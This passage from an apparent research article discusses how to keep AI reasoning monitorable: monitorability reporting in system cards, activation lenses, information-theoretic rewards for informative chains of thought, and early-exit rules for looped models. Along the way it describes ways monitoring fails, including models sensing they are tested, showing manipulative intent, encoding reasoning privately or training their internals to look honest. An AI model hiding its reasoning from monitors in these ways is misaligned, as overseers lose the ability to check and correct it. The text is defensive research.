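Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that releases a model after choosing an architecture without a readable chain of thought should record that choice in the system card.

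Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes such an evaluation part of a filing to the AI Office. draganover asks all leading companies to publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the tasks they can solve without a CoT.

OpenAI told people outside the company that monitorability fell with Astra. But its safety overview doesn't discuss the architecture, so they can't tell how much of the fall came from a choice OpenAI could have made differently. Small-scale experiments could fill that gap without revealing much about the product, for example by testing the no-CoT capability of matched pairs of looped and ordinary models like those in *SMELT*.

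The position paper doesn't recommend for or against showing users the full chain of thought. Users might notice problems that a company misses, but public embarrassment would give the company a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look respectable, which could make the reasoning less informative.

### Monitoring the activations

OpenAI says its results on Astra underline the need for ways to audit models beyond reading the CoT. The Jacobian lens, which needs no written reasoning, is one candidate. It has already detected suspicion of being tested and signs of manipulative intent that did not appear in the output.

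It isn't clear how well such tools would work on latent reasoning. In a looped model, the same layer does different work on different passes, so a lens might need a separate matrix for each pass. Wang and Reid's lens failed at the boundaries between Ouro's passes. For continuous thoughts, Ramjee's probes were too inaccurate to monitor for rare events. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable tool for overseeing agents, and the J-space results are only a step towards that.

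Gurnee and colleagues also propose a way to change the silent reasoning. In counterfactual reflection training, the model learns what to say if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect, such as which ethical principles apply. The training does not directly target the model's behaviour when it isn't interrupted, but that behaviour improved, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

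The result supports the idea that a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak. But if training on what a model would say changes what the lens shows, developers could train the J-space to look good, on purpose or by accident. If the lens shows "honest" after such training, that gives monitors weaker evidence of honesty than the same reading before training.

### Rewarding reasoning that is informative

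A CoT helps a monitor only if it is connected to what the model then does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express this connection as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single answer, the gain in bits is

log₂( p(answer | question and reasoning) / p(answer | question) )

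and mutual information is the average of this over many cases. Suppose an observer who has seen only the question gives a 50 percent chance to the answer the model ends up giving. If reading the CoT raises this to 90 percent, the reasoning has supplied log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the chance stays at 50 percent, the reasoning has told the observer nothing about the answer.

Mutual information between a chain of thought and the model's answer is provably necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract that information. A chain written in a private code might determine the answer completely and still be useless to a monitor without the key.

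Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turn the measure into a training goal. After the usual training, they add a stage that rewards the model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. The reward uses neither a monitor nor labels of good and bad behaviour, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy any particular monitor.

The training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. One had learned to compress its CoT, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the CoT more relevant to the final answer.

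The method puts direct pressure on the CoT, which Korbak and colleagues advise treating with caution, though here the pressure is towards saying more. Its main weakness, which follows from the researchers' own earlier analysis, is that the reward doesn't itself require the text to be readable. Their tests suggest that the text stays readable in practice, perhaps because ordinary language is the easiest code for models to use. The training also doesn't reduce a model's ability to reason silently. It strengthens the habit of writing reasoning down, which a sufficiently capable model could still break.

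### Making the model stop looping and write

Developers of looped models could also limit the unwritten computation directly. The Universal Transformer's ponder cost and Ouro's exit gate were meant to avoid wasted computation, but similar controls could help with oversight. If training rewarded a model for leaving the loop early, the model would have to spread its work on a hard problem over more tokens, where a monitor could read it.

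This would work only if the extra tokens contained the reasoning that the loop would otherwise have done. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 can compute intermediate results while processing a row of meaningless dots, so extra tokens don't necessarily add readable steps. An exit rule would probably need to be combined with something like Bakker and Anwar's reward. It would also lose some of the efficiency that makes looping attractive, since every written step adds another token to generate and store.
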